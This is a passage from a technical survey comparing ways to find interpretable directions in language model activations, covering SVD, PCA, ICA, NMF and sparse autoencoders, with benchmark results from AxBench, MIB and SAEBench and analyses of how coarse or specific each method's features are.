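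Ahmad and colleagues then examined head 6 of layer 9, which earlier work called a "name mover" because it copies names. One query-key direction responds to the first token of any text. Another separates names from actions, with average scores of +3.5 for words like "Kevin" and −4.4 for words like "gave". A third, which they interpret as marking important entities, gives names a score of about 4 to 6 on first mention.

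These directions are narrower than the head, but they still represent broad categories. The third is not a clean category, since it gives "and" a score between 2.9 and 3.9 but a second mention of "Kevin" only 2.1. In the task with years, several directions in one head pick out the same token, so a single function can be spread over many directions. "Fine-grained" in this work means finer than a head or a layer, so a direction can be fine-grained without isolating anything as specific as Monday.

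In the pronoun task, a direction's top tokens also don't reliably show what it does. The singular vector with the largest singular value in head 7 of layer 11 has "herself", "Her" and "hers" among its top tokens, so the 2022 method would label it a feature for "she". But its average activation is 0.77 when the answer is "she" and 0.76 when the answer is "he", and its mask value is almost zero. Two directions in a different head have nearly the same top tokens as each other, and both respond differently to the two kinds of prompt. The token lists alone don't show which directions are useful or how the two useful ones differ.

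Ahmad and colleagues also tested whether the gender directions affect the answer by replacing each direction's activation with its average for the opposite gender. In some runs, they also multiplied the change.

| Multiplier | "He" answers that became "she" | "She" answers that became "he" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.5% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

They describe the control as perfect, but it is perfect only when the changes are amplified. Without amplification, the intervention mostly works one way. It is also added just before the output, where a large enough multiple of almost any vector that favours "she" over "he" should change the answer. The unamplified result for "he" is more convincing, and it comes from changing several directions at once.

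*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) focuses on MLP layers in the GPT-2 family. It treats one vector in each singular pair as a "detector" for a pattern and the other as an "effector" that writes the response, and measures each pair's direct contribution to a prediction. The decomposition requires no training, and the paper reports that it finds the main pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train a second network, such as SAEs.

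SVD is fast and faithful to the weights, but neither advantage implies that a singular vector represents one concept. In GPT-2 Small, each of an MLP layer's 3,072 neurons has its own output vector. SVD replaces these with at most 768 orthogonal vectors, each of which can depend on every neuron in the layer. As with PCA on MLP activations, this could make the readable pieces coarser.

### Learned structure among the smallest singular values

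Both the 2022 labelling and many compression methods concentrate on the largest singular values. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, checked whether this overlooks anything by comparing trained matrices with random ones. For a large random matrix with sides m ≤ n, the Marchenko–Pastur law puts nearly all the singular values between

s(1 − √(m/n)) and s(1 + √(m/n))

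where s is the standard deviation of the entries times √n. For a square matrix the range is 0 to 2s, so a small value is nothing unusual. For an MLP matrix with one side four times as long as the other, the range is 0.5s to 1.5s, and values below 0.5s suggest that training has deliberately weakened a direction.

They found singular values outside the range expected for a random matrix in BERT, Pythia and Llama 3.1 8B, at the top of the spectrum and, in several of the non-square matrices, at the bottom too. They then compared the singular vectors with the principal components of the activations entering each matrix. In one of BERT's MLP matrices, the vectors at both ends of the spectrum had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with their closest component, compared with about 0.12 expected for a random vector in 768 dimensions. Vectors in the middle of the spectrum matched much less closely.

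To see whether the model depended on these directions, Staats and colleagues sorted Pythia's singular values by size, split them into ten equal groups, and set one group at a time to zero. Removing the largest values hurt predictions most. In the MLP matrices, however, removing the smallest values hurt predictions more than removing groups from the middle.

The smallest singular values became more important when BERT was trained further on a set of yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest group before this training barely changed the final accuracy, but removing it afterwards reduced accuracy sharply. The 2025 version of *Small Singular Values Matter* reports that the smallest of the ten groups can then be the third most influential.

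Someone who reads only the top 30 or 50 singular vectors may therefore miss directions the model depends on, including some it uses for a task it learned late. Franco and colleagues found something similar in Pythia's attention heads, where the largest contributions to attention often came from the smallest singular values. It is unknown whether these directions are also more specific. A direction that matches a principal component reflects structure in the activations, but principal components are themselves often mixtures of concepts.

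## Tests against labelled concepts

Researchers can start with a concept, label text that does and doesn't contain it, and measure how well a factor tells the two apart. They are less likely to see patterns that aren't there this way than when they name a factor from its top examples, but the result depends heavily on which text without the concept they use. Only text about closely related concepts can show that a factor is too broad.

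### How AxBench works

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared PCA with eleven other ways of detecting concepts in two open models from Google, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. They used the residual stream at two layers of each model, with 500 concepts per layer. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 passages that contain it, and the Gemma model supplied 72 ordinary passages. Each method used these 144 passages to find or select a direction, which was then tested on about 72 others.

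The test passages include what Wu and colleagues call hard negatives. GPT-4o-mini lists words related to the concept, looks for one with a second, unrelated meaning, and writes a passage that uses the word in that sense. For a concept about rivers, it might write about a bank that lends money. A direction that only detects the token "bank" would score badly.

Hard negatives can expose a feature that mixes two senses of a word, but they reveal little about how broad a feature is. "Tuesday" has no common second meaning, so the procedure would not use passages about Monday as negatives for it. One of the full concept lists contains at least five entries about errors in code, including "error messages related to system calls and file operations". A direction for coding errors in general could do well on all five, because passages about one are not used as negatives for another.

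To score a passage, a method takes the dot product of its direction with each token's activation and combines the results into one number. The measure of success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random passage with the concept scores higher than a random passage without it, with ties counting as half. If two passages with the concept score 5 and 3, and two without it score 4 and 1, the passage with the concept scores higher in three of the four comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

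The main directions come from the following calculations:

- **Difference-in-means** subtracts the average activation in passages without the concept from the average in passages with it.
- **PCA** takes only the passages with the concept, subtracts their mean activation, and keeps the first principal component.
- **LAT** (linear artificial tomography) pairs up activations from all 144 passages at random, scales the difference within each pair to length one, and keeps the first principal component of these differences.
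- **SAE** uses a single feature from a published sparse autoencoder, namely the one whose label supplied the concept.

Wu and colleagues also used the directions for steering, adding a multiple of each one to the model's activations while it answered ordinary instructions. GPT-4o-mini separately rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. For each concept, the researchers chose the multiple that scored best on five instructions and tested it on another five.

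| Method | Role of the labels | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | Compute the direction | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | Compute the direction | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | None | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, feature chosen by AUROC | Choose the feature | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | Train a classifier | 0.914 | – |
| LAT | None | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| SAE | None | 0.695 | 0.165 |
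| PCA | Select the passages | 0.652 | 0.105 |

These figures are averages over the four layers. PCA's AUROC was about 0.71 at both layers of the smaller model, but only 0.56 at layer 20 of the larger one, which is little better than guessing.

### What PCA's low score means

Difference-in-means succeeded, so the activations must contain these concepts, and a single direction can detect most of them. PCA, applied to the same activations, missed them. Barez and colleagues take this as a sign that PCA's constraints fit neural networks poorly. But the experiment used only one principal component per concept, calculated from that concept's own passages. It did not compute a full set of components on general text and search it for the best match.

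Allowing PCA only one component makes the test severe, because the concept has to be the largest source of variation in its passages. Suppose the concept appears on a tenth of the tokens, with strength 1. By the formula for variance, it contributes 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to the total. An unrelated distinction, such as the one between the instruction and the answer, might split the tokens in half and contribute 0.25 at the same strength. PCA would then return the unrelated distinction first. If the concept were equally present on every token, subtracting the mean would remove it, as it did with the "animal" direction in the dog and cat example.

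Wu and colleagues found no significant difference between running PCA on only the passages that contain the concept and running it on all the passages. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.8 into roughly 0.2, so PCA's average AUROC depends partly on which way its components happen to point.

The two SAE rows use the same dictionary and show how much the choice of component matters. The AUROC was 0.695 when Wu and colleagues chose features by their published labels, and 0.917 when they used the training passages to choose the feature that detected each concept best. The table has no equivalent row for PCA. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 principal components at each layer, and one of the later ones might detect a given concept well. The first component's low score is good evidence that variance is a poor guide to a particular concept, but it is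 little evidence about whether orthogonal directions can represent narrow concepts.

The source of the concepts also complicates the comparison. Wu and colleagues took them from Neuronpedia, a public website with automatically written labels for SAE features. They attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to inaccurate labels, although using concepts that started as descriptions of SAE features should favour SAEs. They also acknowledge that the labels tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract patterns. Such narrow concepts are unfavourable to PCA too, because they rarely account for much variance.

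Many of the concepts are easy to detect from vocabulary. A classifier that only counted the words in each passage, without using the language model, reached an AUROC of 0.914. A score of 0.9 therefore doesn't imply a deep or precise representation of a concept. Wu and colleagues also tried a more realistic mixture in which only about 1% of the passages contained the concept. PCA and LAT did considerably worse, but the ranking of the methods hardly changed.

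### What the steering scores add

The steering scores are low for every method that adds a direction. An answer scores at least 1 overall if none of its three ratings is zero, so PCA's average of 0.105 means that at most about one in ten of its answers had no zeros. The limit is about one in six for SAEs and one in four for difference-in-means. PCA's disadvantage against SAEs is fairly small on this measure. When Wu and colleagues compared the two concept by concept, counting ties as half a win, PCA won 43% of the time.

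Steering tests measure how useful a direction is more than how coarse it is. A broad direction could fail because it makes the model write about Tuesday when the target is Monday, but a specific direction could also fail by making the text incoherent. The linear probe detected concepts almost perfectly but steered slightly worse than PCA. This fits Doumanoglou and colleagues' distinction between the direction that best detects a concept and the one along which a network stores it. AxBench has no results for any form of NMF, though Shafran and colleagues ran their own steering experiments with semi-NMF features.

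### Better results from the same autoencoders

Two later papers argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs. Their criticisms concern how features are selected and labelled, so they are also relevant to PCA and NMF.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish features that mainly respond to the input from features that mainly affect the output. One feature at layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B is active on the word "primary". Amplifying it a little had no visible effect, and amplifying it a lot made the model repeat "school". A feature for "hair" at layer 22 steered the model into coherent sentences about hair, although the tokens that activated it most were not among the words it promoted.

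To find features that promote particular words, Arad and colleagues take the tokens that a feature's direction should promote, according to the model's output matrix. They then amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure whether one of those tokens becomes much more likely. The resulting "output score" needs no labelled text. Most features in the first half of the model had output scores near zero. Few features scored highly on both responding to a word and promoting it.

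On Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 gave these AxBench steering results:

| Steering method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, as Arad and colleagues ran it, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE with the filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning with small added matrices) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

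The filter helps, but most of the improvement at layer 31 occurs without it and must come from other differences in the set-up. Filtering also drops the concepts whose features don't steer well, while the LoRA and prompting figures cover all 500. Still, the experiment shows that a good label for what activates a feature is a poor guide to what the feature does. The same would apply to principal components, which could also be filtered by output score.

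Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic labels with human ones. They ran Gemma 2 9B on posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with its topics, and matched SAE features to tags such as "baseball". On several forums, the matched features steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, though still worse than prompting. Leaving out the output score made little difference, which suggests that the better labels accounted for most of the improvement. Prompting also improved with the new labels, so the concepts may have been easier. They also found cases where the AxBench judge gave a concept rating of zero to text that clearly matched the label.

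Jørgensen and Hansen's matching procedure comes closer to measuring coarseness than AxBench does. A feature for sport in general would have high recall for the tag "baseball", because it would be active on nearly all posts with that tag, but low precision, because it would also be active on many posts about other sports. A feature for one baseball team would have high precision but low recall. Jørgensen and Hansen combine precision and recall into an F1 score that weights false alarms heavily, so it penalises broad features more than narrow ones. They applied the procedure only to SAEs, but it would work equally well for the components of PCA or NMF.

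### Testing the description of a feature

The case for SAEs over the classical methods began with a different kind of score. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) had a language model describe a feature from examples, then predict from the description alone how active the feature would be on each token of other text. Closer predictions gave the feature a higher interpretability score. They averaged the scores over 150 features each from SAEs, PCA, ICA, the individual coordinates of the residual stream and random directions. They used both text fragments that strongly activated the feature and random fragments.

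The SAE features scored far higher overall, but their advantage shrank with depth. At layer 4 they scored about as well as ICA features, and in the final layer barely better than the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that SAEs may work less well in later layers, or that later features are harder to describe because they are more complex and are best explained by their effect on the output.

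Like the test that Tigges and colleagues used on neurons, the score measures how well a feature matches its description, however broad that description is. A narrower feature could score worse if its description missed the exact condition that activates it. PCA's low score is therefore evidence that its components are hard to describe, perhaps because they mix unrelated things, but it doesn't show whether they are broad or narrow.

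ICA did comparatively well, and *ICA Lens* (2026) has since argued that earlier work underestimated the method. The paper finds that ICA can compete with public SAEs and takes less compute to fit, although ICA cannot return more directions than the space has dimensions.

### Separating and combining colours and shapes

Pictures make it easier to test a concept against its close neighbours. In *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024) used about 1,000 images from CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes. Each image showed a single red, green or blue sphere, cube or cylinder. They decomposed the vectors that CLIP computes for these images and, for each concept, reported the component with the highest AUROC. This is much closer to a search through a whole basis than the AxBench test is, and it tests coarseness better because the negatives for "red"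 are green and blue objects that otherwise look the same.

| Concept | PCA | Semi-NMF |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.985 | 0.793 |
| Green | 0.996 | 0.818 |
| Blue | 0.972 | 0.836 |
| Sphere | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Cube | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Cylinder | 0.977 | 0.998 |
| Average | 0.984 | 0.907 |

PCA does very well here, unlike on AxBench. Colour and shape are almost the only things that vary between the images, so each accounts for a large share of the variance. PCA can evidently return specific components when the concepts of interest dominate the data.

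Stein and colleagues then asked whether the components combine correctly. If one component measures "red" and another "sphere", a weighted sum of the two should pick out red spheres. They trained a linear model to do this for all nine combinations and measured its average precision, which is 1 when every correct image ranks above every incorrect one. The score was 0.981 for PCA, 0.780 for semi-NMF and 0.568 for random directions. They conclude that semi-NMF's factors can separate concepts well, with an average AUROC of 0.907, but still fail to combine correctly.

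A simpler explanation, which the average hides, is that semi-NMF separated the shapes almost perfectly but the colours only moderately. A poor measure of "red" would spoil any prediction of "red sphere". The colour scores may be low because some factors represent a colour and a shape together. Every one of the nine combinations had a semi-NMF factor with an AUROC of at least 0.94, and the best factor for green cubes scored 1.000. If a factor responded only to green cubes and ranked all other images at random, its AUROC for "green" would be about 0.67. Such factors would be too narrow to represent a colour in general, whereas the usual complaint about matrix decomposition is that its features are too broad.

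High detection scores also don't guarantee that a component points in the right direction. Stein and colleagues estimated each concept's true direction from the average vector of the images that contain it. The average cosine similarity between these directions and the matching components was only 0.58 for PCA and 0.73 for semi-NMF. In the earlier example with three concepts at 120°, for instance, the axis (0, 1) ranks φ₂ above the other two concepts without error, although its cosine with φ₂ is 0.87. Steering with such a component would be less accurate, even though it detects the concept well.

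The true directions for colours were roughly at right angles to those for shapes, but the three colours were not at right angles to one another, and neither were the three shapes. Neither method imposes this pattern, so Stein and colleagues designed one that finds one attribute at a time. It finds a subspace in which the images fall into clear clusters, takes the cluster centres as concepts, removes that subspace and repeats. On CLEVR, its directions had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the true ones. Requiring right angles between independent attributes seems to have done no harm here, but requiring them among the values of one attribute would have ruled out a correct answer.

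The results for language were much weaker. Stein and colleagues repeated the combination test on activations from Llama 2 13B Chat, using true and false statements about animals, companies and inventions. PCA scored 0.467, almost the same as random directions at 0.461, while semi-NMF scored 0.525 and the new method scored 0.545. Even the directions computed from the labels reached only 0.625. Either the model does not combine truth and topic by simple addition, or averages are a poor estimate of the directions it uses for them. PCA's success on coloured shapes is therefore weak evidence of how well it works on text.

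On a larger collection of newsgroup posts, a classifier was 62.0% accurate with PCA components as inputs, 62.2% with semi-NMF components and 61.7% with the new method's components. This tests how useful the components are together, not whether each one matches a single concept, since a classifier can combine many mixed components.

### Predicting a classifier from its concepts

The rankings changed when the components had to be useful to a reader. Poché and colleagues measured how well concepts help a simulator, GPT-4o-mini, predict a text classifier's decisions. NMF ranked first, SAEs and ICA tied for second, and the classifier's raw coordinates came next. PCA and SVD ranked last, below giving the simulator no explanation, so their concepts generally made its predictions worse.

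PCA and SVD were worse than no explanation in some tests, but on biographies from ten occupations they did slightly better, and giving no explanation ranked last. They did worst on the film reviews, where the simulator could probably guess most of the classifier's decisions from the text alone. To prevent such guessing, Poché and colleagues also ran versions with anonymous classes, in which "Surgeon" became "Class_0". Explanations clearly helped in those versions, but they made no measurable difference when the simulator had the real names.

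Poché and colleagues attribute the success of NMF and SAEs to their non-negative, sparse amounts. PCA and SVD compress information from all the texts into as few dimensions as possible, so each component helps describe many texts. Having to interpret both the positive and negative sides of each component may add to the difficulty. The comparison is not entirely even, because NMF could run only on the two classifiers that the team had fine-tuned to have positive embeddings. On one of these, the raw coordinates ranked above every decomposition, so the fine-tuning itself may have made the classifier easier to explain. On the unaltered classifiers, SAEs and ICA took the top two places.

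The experiments give one hint about detail. The team tried between 3 and 500 concepts for each method, and the best number was often very high, even though the simulator saw only the most important concepts. A larger set may contain more specific concepts, which help the reader more. Otherwise, the ranking measures usefulness. PCA's low rank shows that its components communicate badly, which could be because they are broad, mixed or two-sided.

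### Changing one fact at a time

PCA has done better than SAEs in tests that look for the part of an activation that carries one piece of information. *RAVEL* (Huang et al., 2024) builds such a test from facts about entities. For example, a researcher can replace some components of a model's activation for the word "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo". If those components carry only the country, the model should now place Paris in Japan but still give the right answer about its continent. Components that mix country and continent would change both answers.

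*MIB* (Mueller and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that includes this test and several others. For each variable, Mueller and colleagues used labelled examples to learn which components to replace, and compared the raw coordinates of the activation, principal components and SAE features. SAE features did worst of the three on nearly all tasks. The main exception was a multiple-choice task, where PCA did very poorly. Neither PCA nor SAEs generally improved on the raw coordinates, and a supervised method that learns new directions from the labels did best throughout. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) used the same kind of comparison, and PCA and SAEs scored almost the same in two of its settings. Both scored 32 in one, and PCA scored 37 and SAEs 38 in the other.

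One possible reason for PCA's advantage is that a full set of principal components reconstructs the activation exactly. Huang and colleagues point out that an SAE can do so only if its reconstruction error is zero, which never happens in practice. Replacing SAE features may therefore disturb other information in the activation, even if the features are specific.

Of these experiments on language models, the test with facts about entities measures coarseness most directly, because it penalises any effect on related facts. But it tests sets of components, so its result does not show that any single component matches a fine distinction. For example, PCA passes if 40 principal components together encode the country without affecting the continent, even if each of the 40 is an uninterpretable mixture.

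The best set of directions may also differ from one kind of text to another. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides activation space into regions and fits separate directions to each. On the facts about entities, this method scored 3 to 16 points higher than PCA and SAEs. We would expect such a gain if Barez and colleagues are right that variance over all text misses patterns specific to one context.

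## Directions chosen by something other than variance

PCA ranks directions by variance, keeps them at right angles, and returns no more of them than the space has dimensions. If its components are coarse or mixed, any of these properties could be the cause. Independent component analysis (ICA) helps separate these possible causes. It has the same limit on the number of directions, but it chooses those along which the data look least like a bell curve. If ICA finds better features than PCA in the same activations, that limit can't explain the difference. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of ranking by variance, because ICA also relaxes the right-angle requirement.

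### How ICA works

Independent component analysis (ICA) treats each activation as a sum of concept directions in varying amounts. It assumes that the amounts are statistically independent, so knowing how much of one concept is present doesn't help predict how much of any other is. Barez and colleagues note that ICA provably recovers the directions if this assumption holds and there are as many concepts as dimensions. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly in a language model.

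The method has three steps:

1. **Centring.** Subtract the mean activation.
2. **Whitening.** Run PCA and divide each component by its standard deviation. The data then have a variance of 1 in every direction.
3. **Rotation.** Turn the axes until the values along them are as far from a bell curve as possible.

Whitening removes the differences in variance, so the rotation has to be chosen another way. *Independent Component Analysis* (Miettinen, 2015) uses the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of independent quantities is closer to a bell curve than the quantities themselves. Values along a direction that mixes two concepts should therefore be closer to a bell curve than values along a direction for either one. This fails if the amounts of two concepts are both bell-shaped, because every rotation of the two then gives the same distribution.

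A simple measure of the distance from a bell curve is excess kurtosis. For values z with a mean of zero, it is

κ = (average of z⁴) / (average of z²)² − 3

A bell curve has κ = 0, and κ is large when most values are near zero and a few are extreme. For a concept that has the same strength on a fraction p of the tokens and is absent from the rest, it works out as

κ = 1/(p(1 − p)) − 6

| Share of tokens, p | Strength | Variance | Excess kurtosis |
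|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | −2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 0.001 | 3 | 0.009 | 995 |

The rare concept, which PCA would rank last, has the highest kurtosis. Its strength doesn't affect its kurtosis unless there are more concepts than dimensions, in which case every direction picks up traces of other concepts. Kurtosis can miss a concept that appears on about a fifth of the tokens, because its kurtosis is almost the same as a bell curve's. FastICA, the usual algorithm, replaces z⁴ with log cosh z, which gives extreme values less weight.

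Whitening also lets ICA separate concepts that overlap. Suppose two concepts have directions with a cosine of 0.5 and occur independently, each on 1% of tokens at the same strength. PCA returns their sum and their difference. The concepts point along (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5) on those axes, and the first axis has three times the variance of the second. Whitening shrinks the first axis relative to the second, which moves the concepts to (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), apart from a common scale, and puts them at right angles. The kurtosis is 95 along each concept and 47.5 along each of PCA's axes, so ICA turns the axes by 45° and finds both concepts. Undoing the whitening restores their original angle of 60°.

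ICA's directions are orthogonal only after whitening. As in PCA, the amounts of any two components must still have zero correlation over the whole data set, so two concepts that tend to occur together can't both have an exact component.

### Fitting ICA to language models

In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han blame ICA's earlier results on standard software packages, which they consider too brittle for language models. Cunningham and colleagues used one such package. Liu and Han fitted their own version of ICA to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, using one million activations for each layer of the residual stream. They also fitted it to each model's table of token embeddings, which are the vectors for tokens before the model adds any context.

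Residual streams contain a few tokens with extremely long activation vectors, and a few ICA components tend to oscillate without settling. Standard FastICA accepts a fit only when every component has settled, so these few can cause it to reject a whole layer. Liu and Han made three changes:

- They scaled every activation to length one before centring.
- If the strict rule failed, they accepted a fit in which 95% of the components had settled, and flagged the others as unstable.
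- If that failed too, they halved the number of components and tried again.

On GPT-2 Small, the standard procedure succeeded for 2 of the 12 layers, and the first two changes raised this to 10. The third change leaves some layers with fewer ICA components than dimensions, so ICA's successes in those layers can't come from having more directions than PCA.

As expected, the ICA components were much further from a bell curve than random directions. More surprisingly, the directions of public SAEs were between the two, although SAE training doesn't optimize for high kurtosis. This suggests that a sparsity penalty and ICA's rule favour some of the same directions. The overlap is only partial, since most ICA components had a moderate cosine similarity with their closest SAE direction. One GPT-2 component, for the word "after", had a cosine similarity of 0.44 with its closest SAE feature, which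 was also the most active SAE feature on the component's top example.

### How specific the components are

Liu and Han tested how much context each component needs by taking the tokens with its highest scores, cutting away the preceding text, and measuring how many tokens they had to keep for the component to remain among the 15 strongest. Components with high kurtosis generally needed less context, with correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. The "after" component has a kurtosis of 298 and needs only the word itself. A Gemma component for discussions of immigration policy has a kurtosis of 6.3 and needs about five tokens. ICA's rule thus tends to select narrow, local patterns, whereas PCA's tends to select common ones.

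Liu and Han sampled 50 settled components from each model, and expert annotators labelled whichever side of each component had the strongest example. The annotators were highly confident of 127 of the 150 labels and could not interpret 8 components. The labels included single words, letters, phrases, topics and repeated patterns. Words were the largest group, with 54.

A second expert tested the 127 confident labels by writing pairs of prompts, one that should activate the component and a similar one that should not. For the label "gaming language", advice not to fight before the dragon scored 21.5, while advice not to leave before dinner scored 0.2. The expert judged 121 of the labels supported and the other 6 partly supported.

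This test is stricter than reading top examples, because a label can fail it. The revised labels were often narrower. For example, "Scientific research, citation" became the full stop at the end of a title in a list of references, so the first label had made a very specific component look coarse. But the second expert saw the original label before designing the test, and no one audited PCA components or SAE features in the same way. The audit shows that most ICA components are readable, but not how much of this is due to ICA's rule.

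In a passage that uses "bank" four times, a woman deposits a check at a bank, later sits on a grassy bank, and reflects that the same word applies to both. GPT-2's strongest components don't include one for "river bank". At layer 10, the components for the grassy bank include crouching or sitting, body movement, and areas or fields, while those for the bank with the check include "department" and "investment". Each component is broader than the sense of the word, and only their combination identifies that sense. The two senses separate gradually across layers, and at layer 8 "financial" is still among the five strongest components for the grassy bank.

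The last use of "bank" in the passage refers to a river bank, but it too has "investment" and "department" at layer 10. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, and only counters, accounts and vaults appear in the sentence before that word. Someone who labelled the tokens by their meaning in the finished sentence would count this as an error by the component, though it accurately reflects the text available to the model at that point.

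ICA components also tend to cover longer stretches of text than SAE features do. In a sentence about visiting the bank, a "financial" component in GPT-2 became active at "bank" and stayed active near "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". SAE features in the same sentence mostly peaked on one token or a short span. Liu and Han examined only one GPT-2 sentence in detail, with further examples from the other models, so the size of the difference is uncertain. If the pattern is general, ICA is better for identifying a passage's topic, such as money, and an SAE is better for finding which word caused a change.

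Liu and Han also used the annotated components to check public SAE labels. Neuronpedia labels one Gemma SAE feature as encouragement and positive affirmations, with no mention of gender. The closest ICA component seemed to represent stories centred on women, so they tested the SAE feature on variations of one sentence. Its value was 99.5 for a woman who loves books, travel and beauty, 77 when they changed only the woman to a man, and 41 for a man who loves cars, football and video games.

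### Probing and removing small sets of features

SAEBench, a widely used collection of tests for SAEs, includes two that Liu and Han ran on ICA. The first, sparse probing, measures how few features one needs to recognise a concept. For world news, for example, it works as follows:

1. Average each feature's activation over every article.
2. Select the k features whose averages differ most between world news and other news.
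3. Train a linear probe on those k features alone and measure its accuracy on new articles.

If one feature matches the category, k = 1 is enough, but if many components each hold a small part of it, accuracy is low until k is large. The positive and negative sides of each ICA or PCA component count as separate features.

ICA was consistently more accurate than PCA in all three models, and competitive with the public SAEs. On one layer of Gemma, it also did better than SAEs restricted to smaller dictionaries. Since ICA has no more directions than PCA, the number of directions can't explain PCA's lower accuracy. The cause must be the rule for choosing directions, PCA's requirement that they be at right angles to each other, or the scaling that Liu and Han applied before fitting ICA.

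The result is weaker evidence of how fine the features are, because world news is a broad category that a broad feature could detect perfectly. Components that were merely broad should also have done well, so PCA's low accuracy suggests that its components mix different things.

The second test, targeted probe perturbation, measures whether removing features affects one class without disturbing the others. It trains a probe for each class, sets the N features most associated with one class to zero, and rebuilds the activation. The score is roughly

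damage to the target's probe − average damage to the other probes

Liu and Han compared ICA only with SAEs here. ICA did better when N was small or moderate, and SAEs matched or overtook it when N was large. This is partly because ICA has fewer features. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, it has at most 4,608 one-sided features, so removing 500 takes out at least 11% of them, compared with about 3% for an SAE with 16,000 features. Removing many ICA features is therefore more likely to disturb other classes.

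There are good reasons to discount this second result. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) evaluated the tests used to score SAEs. One experiment used artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions, so Chanin could measure how closely each SAE's directions matched the true ones. Across 35 trained SAEs and a few controls, a good test should give higher scores to the SAEs with closer matches.

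| Test | Features used | Correlation with the true match |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 1 | 0.70 |
| Sparse probing | 4 | 0.76 |
| Sparse probing | 16 | 0.49 |
| Targeted perturbation | 10 | −0.03 |
| Targeted perturbation | 100 | 0.46 |
| Targeted perturbation | 500 | 0.60 |

At its usual setting of 10 features, targeted perturbation had no relation to quality. The correlations were higher at larger settings, but higher still for directions that the SAEs were too small to be expected to learn, which suggests that the test responds to something other than quality. On real SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, scores at 50 or more features fell during training. The test is also noisy. Five runs on the same SAE at the 50-feature setting averaged 0.094, and two single runs would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable.

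Sparse probing did better, though Chanin found that it hardly distinguishes between good SAEs. On the artificial data with k = 16, nearly every trained SAE was over 99% accurate at detecting a single known direction, though the average cosine with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin also cites earlier work in which random features matched trained SAEs on sparse probing. The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing with 113 data sets, which Liu and Han did not use.

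Chanin examined only SAEs, so these results don't directly show how the tests perform on ICA and PCA. They do suggest reading "competitive with SAEs" loosely. The evidence for ICA's advantage over PCA is stronger because it comes from sparse probing and appears in all three models. Liu and Han cite Chanin's audit and advise against relying on targeted perturbation alone.

### Concepts that do not fit on one direction

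ICA chooses directions by a different criterion but still describes each concept with a single direction, and some concepts may need several. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran PCA on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for sentences that differed mainly in the day of the week. The days formed a ring, as in earlier work. When they moved an activation gradually from the Wednesday average to the Thursday average, the model's predictions also changed gradually, which is evidence that the arrangement affects what the model does.

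To see why a ring needs two directions, place the seven days evenly around a circle of radius one and measure each day along Monday's direction:

| Day | Value along Monday's direction |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1 |
| Tuesday and Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday and Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday and Friday | −0.90 |

A feature that is active only above 0.62 would detect Monday alone. But the value along the direction cannot distinguish Tuesday from Sunday, and adding the direction to a Thursday activation would move it across the circle, away from any day. Identifying all seven days, or moving from one to the next, requires a second coordinate.

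ICA has no advantage over PCA on such a ring. Kurtosis, like variance, is the same along every direction in the plane (the average of z⁴ is always ⅜), so it gives no reason to place an axis on Monday.

SAEs can divide up the ring because their features have thresholds. Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on the same layer of Llama and found features selective for individual days. For calendar years, most SAEs had some features for the last digit, which became active every ten years, and others for the decade. The SAEs used considerably more features to reconstruct these shapes than the shapes have dimensions. The features were narrow enough to pick out single days, but none represented the whole week or the order of its days.

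A method can be too fine as well as too coarse. PCA recovered the whole ring when the researchers gave it only sentences about days. The SAEs found separate features for individual days, and the researchers had to work out which ones belonged together. Features with similar directions did not reliably belong to the same shape, and patterns of which features were active together were a better guide.

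### Searching for whole subspaces

If some concepts occupy several dimensions, a method could look for those dimensions together. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, do this by dividing activation space into orthogonal subspaces. They assume that concepts come in groups of mutually exclusive values. The current word can't be both "Monday" and "Tuesday", so the directions for those two values can overlap with little risk of confusion. The current word and the topic of the passage are present at once, so storing them at right angles matters more.

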